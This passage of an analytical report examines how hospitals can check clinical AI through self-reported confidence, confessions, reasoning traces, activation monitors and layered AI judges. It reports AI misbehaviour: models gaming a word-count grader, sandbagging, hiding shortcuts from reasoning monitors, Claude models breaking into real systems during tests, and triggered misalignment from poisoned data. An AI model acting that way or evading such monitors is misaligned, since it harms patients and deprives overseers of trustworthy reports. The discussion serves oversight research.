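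*Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models, each on the same 2,000 multiple-choice questions from medical exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, a second prompt showed the model its answer and asked for a certainty score from 0 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest calibration error (0.060), although two other models were more accurate. GPT-5 was the most accurate (91.1%) and nearly as well calibrated (0.063). Gemini 2.5 was almost as accurate as GPT-5 but overconfident, with an error of 0.094, and GPT-4o had the highest error (0.127). All six models are now at least a year old. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 questions not specific to medicine, also found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

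The error, averaged over the six models, ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With only 100 questions per specialty, even a perfectly calibrated model would probably show an error of 0.02 to 0.04 by chance, so the skin disease result may be about as good as this test can measure. The preventive medicine result is too high to be due to chance, and a hospital that checked only the overall figure would miss it.

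Boie and colleagues also write that an error of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. That doesn't follow, because a model that always gives 60% confidence and is right half the time has an error of 0.10 but is never confidently wrong.

Other medical tests gave worse results. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, which tested older models, stated certainty was almost unrelated to accuracy (the highest correlation was 0.124), and the models expressed high confidence in 88.4% of the answers with the lowest accuracy score. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found that every open model it tested on questions about medical images was overconfident, and that larger versions were no better. But Boie and colleagues found better calibration in the larger GPT-5 models, so size may help in some families but not others. Medical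 tuning doesn't guarantee good calibration either. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), which scored how models spread their confidence over several possible diagnoses, two general Gemini 3 models did best and several medically adapted models had negative scores.

A hospital can sometimes use the probability the model assigned to its answer instead of the model's stated confidence. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found these probabilities better calibrated than stated confidence in every model tested, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4o. However, most commercial services don't return these probabilities.

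### Declining to answer

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 medical exam questions, with the correct option in each replaced by "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". The models chose that option between 15.6% and 38.2% of the time. GPT-5, the only one that was well calibrated on the original questions, chose it 19.2% of the time.

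This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the researchers left the text of each question intact. A model could have enough information to work out the right answer and then find it missing from the list, and "insufficient information" would describe that problem poorly. GPT-5's average confidence also fell from 81% to 69% when the correct option was missing, which suggests that its confidence gave some warning even when its choice of answer did not. GPT-4o's average confidence fell only from 91% to 86%.

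When the same team added warnings such as "Some clinical details may be incomplete" to the original questions, the models stayed as confident as before. The team criticizes them for this, but a well-calibrated model should have stayed about as confident, because the warnings removed no facts and accuracy barely changed.

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) describes a better test, which uses a language model to delete the details that a question's answer depends on and adds an option to abstain. Human annotators judged that abstaining was the right response to 77.55% of a sample of these questions. The tested models abstained on only 13.16% of the questions where they should have, and 71.43% of their abstentions were correct.

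Machcha and colleagues' figures don't support even their conclusion that models rarely abstain unnecessarily. If a model had abstained at random, 78% of its abstentions would have been right, because abstaining was appropriate for 78% of the questions. The percentages also fit a sample of just 49 questions, in which the models abstained on 5 of the 38 they should have declined and 2 of the 11 they should have answered. If that was the sample, the results are no evidence that the models were either more or less likely to abstain when they should have.

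In the larger and more informative part of the study, offering an option to abstain raised the models' uncertainty more than deleting key facts did. The team measured uncertainty without asking the models to report it. They took the probability a model gave each option and used questions with known answers to set a cutoff, so that the options above it would include the correct answer 90% of the time. The more options a model had above the cutoff, the less certain it was, and the less accurate it tended to be. Letting some models reason before answering made them slightly less likely to abstain.

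Models that act as monitors have the same weakness. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians and language models graded written answers and could abstain when unsure. The physicians abstained more on harder questions, but the two models whose grades were closest to the physicians' never abstained. Such a model could grade well overall and still not flag the grades that a physician should recheck.

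An abstention is also more useful if the AI names the missing information. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives 2 points out of 5 to a general hedge such as "please consult a doctor" and 3 to a response that names the source of the uncertainty, such as a missing chest X-ray. A nurse can then order the X-ray and ask again. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a general model to decline unanswerable questions and explain why, and includes a medical example in which the model lists the missing variables. The explanations still need checking. During testing, they were graded by a model that agreed with human raters on 86% of a sample.

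### Training a model to admit broken rules

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a general reasoning model, that produces a second output on request after its main answer. In this "confession", the model lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgment calls. A good confession from the agent that ordered magnesium without checking the patient's level would list the required check and mark it as not done.

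During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating, and can get more by admitting it.

A model could also try to cheat on the confession, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that admitting the truth is usually easier than lying. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, training will favor fooling the tests. A false denial in the confession might also fool its grader half the time, but a true admission can point to the exact line of code that cheats. If the grader accepts that evidence more than half the time, training will favor the admission.

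OpenAI tested this with a grader that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, and it learned to put a label such as "(12)" after a sentence whatever its real length. As training went on, the grader caught fewer of the failures. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

OpenAI reports that, across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of cases. This figure counts all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so it doesn't show what share of violations went unreported. That share would be about 9% if the model misbehaved in half of the cases, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them. A hospital would need to know the share of violations that the model reports, which is the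 sensitivity of the confession as a monitor.

Confessions also got worse on one test. Barak and colleagues compared a newer version of the model before and after confession training and found that it generally became more likely to admit a violation outright instead of reporting that it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, which gave the model a reason to score below 50%. After training, the model often admitted submitting wrong answers but didn't say why. The team considers these cases borderline. It would matter a great deal to a hospital whether an agent got a dose wrong by accident or on purpose.

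OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not registered a mistake. That eases worries about deliberate deception, but it is less reassuring in medicine, where ordinary mistakes are probably much more common. If an agent copies a potassium of 5.8 as 4.8, there may be nothing in its later processing to mark the number as wrong, and it would then confess to no error. Ghafouri's judges also missed misreported values more often than any other fault, so these errors might go undetected even with a confession added. Nobody has published a test of confessions on a clinical agent that would settle this.

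Training a system to confess could also change how it does its main job, because the same weights produce both outputs. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that stay off while the main model works. This design would suit a regulated product because the maker could add a reporter without altering the model it had tested.

### Describing a standing defect

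A model may admit to a fault in one task, but to report a standing defect it would have to describe a tendency that runs across many tasks. Researchers test this by training a habit into a model and then asking about it. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that models could describe habits they had learned, even when the training changed very little of the model and never included a description of the habit. But the ability was not universal and was specific to each domain. A triage assistant that correctly described its habit of recommending too many scans might be unable to describe its habit of underrating chest pain.

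The answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) found that the rate of confession among 14 models with implanted quirks varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the prompt. A control model with no implanted quirk also produced a specific confession that sounded alarming, but it matched none of the quirks, and its details came largely from the question.

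Models can often confess to traits they don't have. In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers asked models about four traits that nobody had trained into them. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct claimed the traits in 17.5% to 20% of its answers, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. One of the traits was inventing citations, which language models do without special training, so some of those confessions may have been accurate.

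As with a monitor's flags, false confessions matter most when defects are rare. If 5 in 100 clinical tools have a defect and report it 60% of the time, a false-confession rate of 20% among the other 95 would give 22 confessions, only 3 of them true. A rate of 2.5% would give about 5 confessions, with 3 still true.

Applying this research to medicine has a more basic problem. The implanted traits are habits, such as self-promotion, that shape what a model writes, whereas the triage assistant's failure to recognize emergencies in older patients is a mismatch between its advice and what later happened to them. Unless someone gives it the outcomes, it can't calculate that it caught 24 of 40 emergencies. If asked, it might reply that AI tools often do worse on older patients, which is a reasonable guess from medical literature but isn't based on this tool's results.

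### Reasoning traces

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, is also a kind of unrequested self-report. If the triage assistant's trace reads "the form has no temperature, so assume it is normal", a monitor can flag the assumption even if the final advice doesn't mention it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring traces for misbehavior can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The clinical evidence is weaker, since Ghafouri's judges did no better overall with the agent's reasoning than without it.

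A trace can mislead because the model can reach an answer without writing down what determined it. Training can make that more likely, as Google found by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to get a good grade without doing the task properly) reached the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

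According to passages from Google's full report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the same run. If shortcuts themselves increased by that much, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model took without mentioning them would have risen from 11 to 46, but a monitor that counted mentions would have shown a slight improvement, because those would have fallen from 89 to 80.

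The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, but it is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. A clinical vendor could make the same mistake. If it penalized an AI scribe for writing "unsure" in its reasoning because physicians found the hesitation annoying, the scribe might express less doubt but make just as many errors.

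Traces may become less informative even without such accidents. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* described models' limited control over their traces as reassuring, since a model that can't control its trace can't easily hide things from a monitor. OpenAI was less optimistic by November, when its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase control over the trace. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor in this way. The system card for its Astra model, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, already reports that the model's traces reveal less about its misbehavior than those of earlier models.

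Confessions might stay useful for longer than reasoning traces, because they worked even when the model wrote no reasoning. For now, they don't replace traces. In many of Barak and colleagues' tests, a monitor did worse with the confession than with the trace, partly because a confession covers only the instructions it lists, while a trace can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

### Inside access and shared blind spots

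The argument for self-report is that the system has information no outsider has. When writing a confession, a model can draw on the internal activations from its original answer, including processing that never appeared in the trace, while an outside judge sees only text. *Split Personality Training* cites experiments in which models had privileged access to information about themselves, with evidence that their internal states caused the reports. A self-report also takes only one more request to a system the hospital already runs, and OpenAI's method can train a model to confess without anyone labeling which answers broke the rules.

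The argument against relying on self-reports is that the fault behind an error may also prevent the system from recognizing it. If the triage assistant learned to treat a stiff neck as a strained muscle, that training causes both the wrong advice and the high confidence in it. If a scribe's speech recognition drops the word "penicillin", the model that writes the note never receives the information about the allergy, so neither its activations nor an honest confession can reveal it. An outside judge with the recording could catch the omission.

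Which argument is right depends on the fault. Inside access helps when the system has the relevant information but leaves it out of its answer, as when an agent skips a step that its instructions require or guesses a missing value. It doesn't help when the information never reached the system or when training taught it something false. Many of the clinical errors in the earlier sections are of the second kind. Barak and colleagues leave open how much access to activations improves a confession. They propose testing whether a model reports more accurately on its own work than on another model's.

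The incentives created by training are a separate concern. A vendor whose scribe reports many errors will look worse than a competitor whose scribe reports none, even if the competitor's scribe makes more. If hospitals count self-reported errors against a product, they give vendors a commercial reason to deliberately reproduce what happened at Google by accident.

### Reports that a hospital can check

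A hospital doesn't have to decide whether a model is honest in order to use its self-reports. It needs some way to test them against other evidence:

| Self-report | How to check it | What it can be used for |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Compare it with outcomes for several hundred cases in each specialty | Choosing which answers to review first |
| Declining to answer | Remove key facts from test cases and count abstentions | Passing the case to a clinician |
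| Admitting a broken rule | Find the step in the trajectory | Flagging the task for correction |
| Describing a standing defect | Run the tool on past cases with known outcomes | Deciding what to test next |

Admissions of broken rules are the easiest to use. If an agent reports that it skipped a blood test, a program can quickly search the trajectory for the test, so a false admission wastes little time. A report that the assistant underestimates how urgent older patients' cases are takes more work to check, but the hospital can run the assistant on last year's emergencies in people over 80 and count how many it recognizes.

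The absence of a report is much harder to interpret. Suppose an agent skips a required step in 5% of tasks. If it admits 80% of those skips and never reports one that didn't happen, about 1% of the tasks with no admission still have a skipped step, well below the original 5%. If it admits only 13%, the rate at which models abstained in Machcha and colleagues' human-checked sample, the figure is 4.4%, so the absence of an admission provides almost no reassurance. A hospital can measure the admission rate by planting known faults in test cases and counting how many the agent admits. It has to repeat the test whenever the vendor updates the model, because an update can make admissions rarer without making the faults rarer.

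## Whether outputs can reveal an intent to cause harm

When an agent reports that it skipped a blood test, the hospital learns what happened but not why. The agent's instructions may have been unclear, or someone may have tampered with the agent. The agent may also have been working toward a result that harms the patient, though this is much less likely.

### A testable definition of intent

Intent normally implies a mind that wants something, and nobody knows how to establish that for software. A more testable definition of harmful intent is behavior directed toward a harmful result across varied situations. A system with this kind of intent finds another way to cause the harm when someone blocks the usual one, and stops taking an action once it would no longer cause harm. A chess program aims at checkmate in the same sense. Its moves tend toward checkmate whatever its opponent does, and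 a spectator can use that goal to predict them without deciding whether the program wants anything.

The opposing view is that "intent" misdescribes software, even when defined this way, because a language model calculates likely next words. Calling the result intent may lead investigators to look for a motive when they should be looking for a bad dataset. It may also shift blame from the people who built or deployed the system. Similarly, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes one kind of broadly harmful behavior as an "avoidable training artifact". But how a behavior arose is a separate question from how it is organized. Training could accidentally produce a system that persistently pursues harm, and a hospital would need to know about both the persistence and its accidental origin.

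A dispute outside medicine shows why the distinction matters. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration mistake connected the tests to the internet. According to a critic's list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then walked the statement back. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to both poor operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task".

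An AI agent can be willing to cause harm as a side effect of doing its task without aiming to harm anyone. For example, a clinical agent that has to shorten a waiting list might cancel follow-up visits for patients who need them. Those patients could be hurt as badly as if the agent had aimed to harm them.

### Five explanations for one wrong drug

Suppose a doctor asks an AI assistant for a blood pressure drug for a patient whose heart pumps weakly. The assistant recommends diltiazem, which can make that kind of heart failure worse. There are at least five possible explanations:

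| Source of the advice | What may have happened | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The model overlooked the heart failure | Similar cases with the diagnosis made more prominent |
| User's request | The doctor asked for a case in favor of diltiazem | The log of the conversation |
| Manipulation by a third party | Someone planted an instruction in material the assistant read | The same case without that material |
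| Tendency from training | The training data favored diltiazem or taught bad advice | The training data, and many other patients' cases |
| The system's own aim | The model was working toward a harmful result | Cases where reaching that result takes a different action |

The advice could be identical in all five cases. In three of them a person may have meant harm: the user, the third party, or whoever prepared the training data. A hospital that investigates only the software's intent could overlook all three.

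A single wrong answer is weak evidence of tampering. Suppose one assistant in 1,000 has been altered so that it recommends a harmful drug in 5% of cases, while ordinary assistants do so by mistake in 1%. After one harmful recommendation, the probability that the assistant has been altered rises from 0.1% to only about 0.5%. Further harmful recommendations would help rule out chance, but an unintended defect could produce just as many.

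Changing the situation is more informative. The next table compares an assistant that overlooks heart failure, one that favors diltiazem, and one that aims to harm patients:

| Test case | Overlooks heart failure | Favors diltiazem | Aims to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Diltiazem | Diltiazem | Diltiazem |
| Heart failure, diltiazem unavailable | Any common drug, safe or not | A safe drug | Another drug that worsens heart failure |
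| Severe asthma, healthy heart | A safe drug | Diltiazem, which is safe here | Propranolol, which can trigger an asthma attack |

Real assistants would not behave this neatly, and each case would need many repetitions. The test also relies on the assistant behaving the same way during testing as in ordinary use, which is doubtful for the most capable models.

### Reading a model's internal state

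An internal-state monitor reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes to produce each word, either alongside the model's output or instead of it. Developers have to train most such monitors to score one particular property. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested one that produces text instead of a score.

It uses part of a natural-language autoencoder, which consists of two models trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other has to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The descriptions therefore have to preserve information about the activation. The team used a published describing model without any further training, in four steps:

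1. Google's Gemma 3 27B reads a patient's case and writes an answer.
2. A program runs the model over the case and answer again and copies the activations for each token of the answer, at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network.
3. The describing model turns each activation into a short text, and the program joins these texts together.
4. A separate LLM judge reads the joined text and the answer on different occasions, and decides whether each one shows signs of manipulation.

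The judge never saw the patient's case, because an instruction that had manipulated the clinical model could manipulate the judge too.

The cases were 50 hospital discharge summaries and 19 medical images. One manipulation aimed to make the model leave out diagnoses and reassure the reader. The other aimed to make it favor two drug ingredients while appearing neutral. The team tried two versions of each, called A and B here:

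| Aim of manipulation | Input | Version | Flagged from internal state | Flagged from answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omit diagnoses | Text | A | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Omit diagnoses | Text | B | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| Omit diagnoses | Image | A | 18 of 19 | 4 of 19 |
| Omit diagnoses | Image | B | 15 of 19 | 6 of 19 |
| Favor a drug | Text | A | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Favor a drug | Text | B | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
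| Favor a drug | Image | A | 18 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| Favor a drug | Image | B | 15 of 19 | 4 of 19 |

The internal state did significantly better in all eight conditions. For each source, the judge raised 3 false alarms in 138 cases without manipulation.

The results for omissions understate how useful answers are. The manipulated summaries had lost their diagnoses, abnormal findings and medications, but the judge had no record to compare them with. Ghafouri's judges also had no record, and they did no better than chance. A program that compared each summary with the patient's list of diagnoses would probably have caught most of these omissions without access to the model's activations.

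The condition with 7 and 0 flags is the most worrying. The model recommended nifedipine, one of the two target ingredients, in all 50 answers. Each answer looked ordinary because nifedipine is a common blood pressure drug. But the model never recommended it in the cases without manipulation, so a simple monthly count of recommended drugs would have shown a jump from 0 to 50. A count would not help if someone manipulated the advice for only one or two patients.

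The monitor seems to detect an imposed instruction more than its effect on the answer. In version B of the drug manipulation with images, the model recommended nifedipine in only 9 of 19 cases, but the judge flagged 15 based on the internal state, so at least six of the flagged answers didn't recommend the drug. A hospital would still want these flags, because they suggest that someone is trying to manipulate its system.

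### How far the result extends

Two physicians, a resident and a specialist, read 234 of the answers under the same conditions as the judge. They flagged almost none of the answers with omitted diagnoses. They agreed with each other 93.6% of the time (a kappa of 0.78) and with the judge about 82% of the time (kappas of 0.36 and 0.26). Hauke and colleagues attribute the low kappas to the small number of flagged answers and call the judge reliable but conservative. The small number can't fully explain the low kappas, because the physicians had a much higher kappa with each other on the same answers.

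The physicians and the judge disagreed most clearly on the drug manipulation with images. On average, the physicians flagged 87% of version A answers and 74% of version B answers, while the judge flagged 53% and 21%. Using the internal state gave 95% and 79%, which was not significantly better than the physicians. Part of its advantage in those conditions therefore came from comparing it with a judge that read answers poorly. The physicians didn't check any of the descriptions of the internal state.

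When the team repeated the text conditions on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the judge caught 49 and 50 of 50 omissions from the internal state, compared with 13 and 0 from the answer. For the drug manipulation, it flagged 17 of 50 cases in version A and 6 of 50 in version B. It also flagged 6 of 50 cases with no manipulation, so its flags did not distinguish version B from unmanipulated cases.

Even the lower false-alarm rate on Gemma would be a problem in routine use. If one summary in 10,000 had been manipulated, a monitor with that rate would raise more than 200 false alarms for each real case. The monitor would also take a lot of computation, because it has to describe the activations for every token of every answer. A hospital that buys a closed product can't read its activations, so the vendor would have to run the monitor.

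Hauke and colleagues add that the judge's instructions listed the kinds of manipulation under study, so the results apply to known types of attack. The descriptions may sometimes reflect what the describing model already knew rather than what it read from the activations. The team has not yet tested manipulations designed to evade the monitor, which would be the hardest test.

A second experiment tested whether a model's internal state shows that it has registered a request as harmful. The team gave Gemma 20 unsafe medical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 harmless questions. It refused 14 of the unsafe requests and fulfilled 6. Descriptions of its activations while it read the requests contained a safety concern for 11 of the 14 it refused and for none of the harmless questions. They also contained a safety concern for the 6 unsafe requests it fulfilled.

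The evidence supports the claim that information about the danger was present in those six cases but did not lead to a refusal. It does not establish that the model knew the requests were harmful and meant to do harm. All six answers did what a user had asked, which can explain them without assuming the model had an aim of its own. Concern about the danger is also a poor predictor of what the model will do. Refusal language appeared reliably only once the model began to answer, when it was present in all 14 refusals and none of the six fulfilled requests.

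### Harmful tendencies from training data

A third party can also interfere with a clinical AI before a hospital buys it. In data poisoning, an attacker alters training data to make a model behave in undesirable ways. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* explains that clinical language models are vulnerable to this because developers often build them from shared models and public text. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* shows that someone with access to a finished model could make it repeat false medical facts without reducing its performance on other medical tasks.

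Ordinary testing may miss tampering with a model's training data. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) describes a study in which a tiny share of medical misinformation in the training data made harmful answers significantly more likely, yet the corrupted models scored about as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. A good score is therefore weak evidence that no one has tampered with a particular fact, especially if the benchmark doesn't test that fact.

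Training a model on bad medical advice can also affect its answers far outside medicine. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) lists incorrect medical advice and buggy code among the known causes. Harmless versions of the same datasets do not have a comparable effect, so the effect depends on the content of the examples and not just on the additional training.

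Schreiber and Goldstein give an example of the change. They asked one model to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, the model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

How often this happens depends on the model and the data. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code had a consistent effect in only 2 of 12 open models, both very large. Three others showed an effect in one of two training runs. But *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that all four of its models became broadly misaligned after training on each of three datasets, and its examples include bad medical advice. The type of data may explain much of the difference, since other research that Schreiber and Goldstein cite found stronger effects from medical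 data than from code. In their own medical tests, the effect was again stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.90 between model size and effect strength.

Developers can reduce the risk of this wider harm by stopping training early or correcting bad training data. In the code experiments, the models had learned 93% of the task, on average, before the wider harm appeared, so stopping early usually avoided it. In the medical experiments, stopping early avoided a spread to general untruthfulness in 67% of cases. *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026) took a mixture of bad medical advice and harmless chat, and either deleted a quarter of the bad examples or replaced them with correct answers. Replacement cut the rate of misaligned answers by about a third, while deletion had little measurable effect. A vendor therefore can't show that it has removed a model's tendency to give misaligned answers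 just by showing that it removed some bad records.

Wrong answers in training data may cause misalignment even if they aren't malicious. *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026) reports that training a model against its own beliefs can make it misaligned. It builds on an earlier finding that training on invalid solutions to math problems made a model more likely to give "evil" responses. If the same is true of medicine, a developer could cause misalignment by training a well-informed model on carelessly labeled cases.

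Most of these models have a harmful tendency rather than a harmful aim, as defined above, though their advice could harm a patient either way. They give harmful answers in many settings, but nobody has shown that the answers all promote the same result, or that the models try a different approach when someone blocks them.

### Harm that appears only in some contexts

A harmful tendency can also fail to show up in standard tests. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes. Of these, 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model then gave no misaligned answers to general questions and scored as well as before on a truthfulness test. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user mentioned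 a road trip instead.

Attempts to repair a misaligned model can hide the problem without removing it. Researchers trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models passed the standard tests but still gave misaligned answers when a prompt resembled the code they had trained on. In a hospital, the trigger could be as ordinary as the layout of one department's referral form.

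Random sampling would probably miss such a trigger. If it appears in one request in 500 and leads to a harmful answer 8.7% of the time, a hospital that checks 1,000 random requests has an 84% chance of finding no harmful answers. A tester who knew the trigger and used it in 50 requests would have a 99% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Hospitals will rarely know the trigger, but they can at least test a tool with their own forms and templates instead of generic questions.

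### From "none found" to "none present"

Developers of general models have far more access to them than hospitals do, but still struggle to rule out harmful aims. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that widespread, undiscovered severe misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than the company thinks, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than expected. Anthropic's overall rating for this risk rose from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

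METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because alignment training or safeguards had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR states that Anthropic made no redactions and that METR's conclusions did not change.

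METR (2026) had raised similar doubts in March about an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk from the model was very low but not negligible. However, it warned that the model's awareness of being evaluated might have weakened the results, and it noted some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It also said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Such a record is reasonable evidence against frequent, obvious harm, but not against harm that is rare or looks like ordinary error.

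Even improved test results can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models' awareness of the evaluation. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) similarly says of alignment benchmarks in general that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game them.

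Searches can also fail simply because they don't cover all the relevant transcripts. After finding three of the break-ins, Anthropic learned that its search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a set of tests with internet access that contained a fourth incident. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. The second search is much better evidence than the first, although it relied on a Claude model to recognize misconduct by other Claude models.

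As with an agent that admits no broken rule, a clean result is reassuring only if the monitor is sensitive. If the prior probability of a problem is $p$ and the monitor detects it with sensitivity $s$, then, ignoring false alarms, the probability that it is present after a clean result is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has manipulated a particular answer. Hauke and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 98% for version A of the omission manipulation in text, so a clean result would lower that chance to 0.02%. They measured 14% for version B of the drug manipulation in text, so a clean result there would lower it only to 0.86%. Running the same monitor again would add little, because it would probably miss the same cases.

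Nobody knows what value of $s$ to use for a harmful aim that a system developed on its own. Researchers can plant a harmful tendency in a model and count how often a monitor finds it, but an aim that arose on its own might leave different traces, and a system that had one might behave well during testing. Finding no harmful intent therefore doesn't justify concluding that none is present, even if that conclusion is very likely true of today's clinical tools for other reasons.

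One of those reasons is that most clinical tools can do very little on their own. A hospital can keep that advantage by limiting which drugs an agent may order, capping doses, and requiring a clinician to approve anything that staff couldn't quickly reverse. These limits reduce the harm from all five sources of a wrong recommendation, whether or not anyone works out which one was responsible.

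## Who checks the monitor and who acts on its findings

Limits on what an AI agent may order protect patients even if every monitor fails. A hospital that gives an agent more freedom than those limits allow has to rely on its monitors, many of which also use AI.

### The circularity objection

An obvious objection to using AI to check AI runs as follows:

1. Clinical AI makes enough mistakes that something has to check it.
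2. The monitor is also AI, so it makes mistakes too.
3. Something therefore has to check the monitor. If that is also AI, it needs a checker of its own, and so on without end.
4. An AI monitor therefore provides no real assurance.

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) discuss a version of the question of who checks the monitor as the "recursive trust problem" in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*. They report that the developers of QUEST, a framework for human evaluation of medical language models, consider it problematic to use one language model to evaluate another.

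The first two steps are true of LLM judges and supervisory agents. A control chart or a fixed rule can be wrong too, but a person can read through it and find the mistake. The third step is true only while every checker is AI, because the chain ends when a person takes over. The fourth step doesn't follow, because a monitor that misses 10% of faults needs checking but still catches the other 90%. Medicine already depends on fallible checks, such as second readings of pathology slides. Li, Akhtar and colleagues cite a comparison in which clinicians' ratings had an intraclass correlation of only 0.43.

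The chain of monitors doesn't have to be long. Suppose an AI scribe produces 1,000 faulty notes and each monitor misses 10% of the faulty notes it checks. If their misses are independent, one monitor leaves 100 undetected, a second leaves 10 and a third leaves 1. At some point, another monitor would prevent too little harm to justify its cost.

An imperfect monitor therefore adds safety if its errors differ from those of the tool and the other checks, and if the hospital can measure how often the monitor is wrong. People also have to read a sample of the outputs it passed, or nobody will learn when its errors change. If a hospital can't meet these conditions, the objection is largely right.

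### How much a second check adds

Take two checks that each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, they jointly miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they always miss the same faults, they jointly miss 10%, and the second check adds nothing. In general, if each check misses a share $m$ of faults and their misses have a correlation of $r$, the share that both miss is

$$m^2+r\,m(1-m)$$

Systems developed separately don't necessarily fail independently. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment with 27 separately developed versions of a program. In a million tests of each version, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, so even programs with different designs tend to fail on the same ones.

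Language models from different companies also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decide whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard was the majority verdict of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar\phi$, was 0.39. Kohli converted this into the number of independent votes that $k$ judges are worth:

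$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

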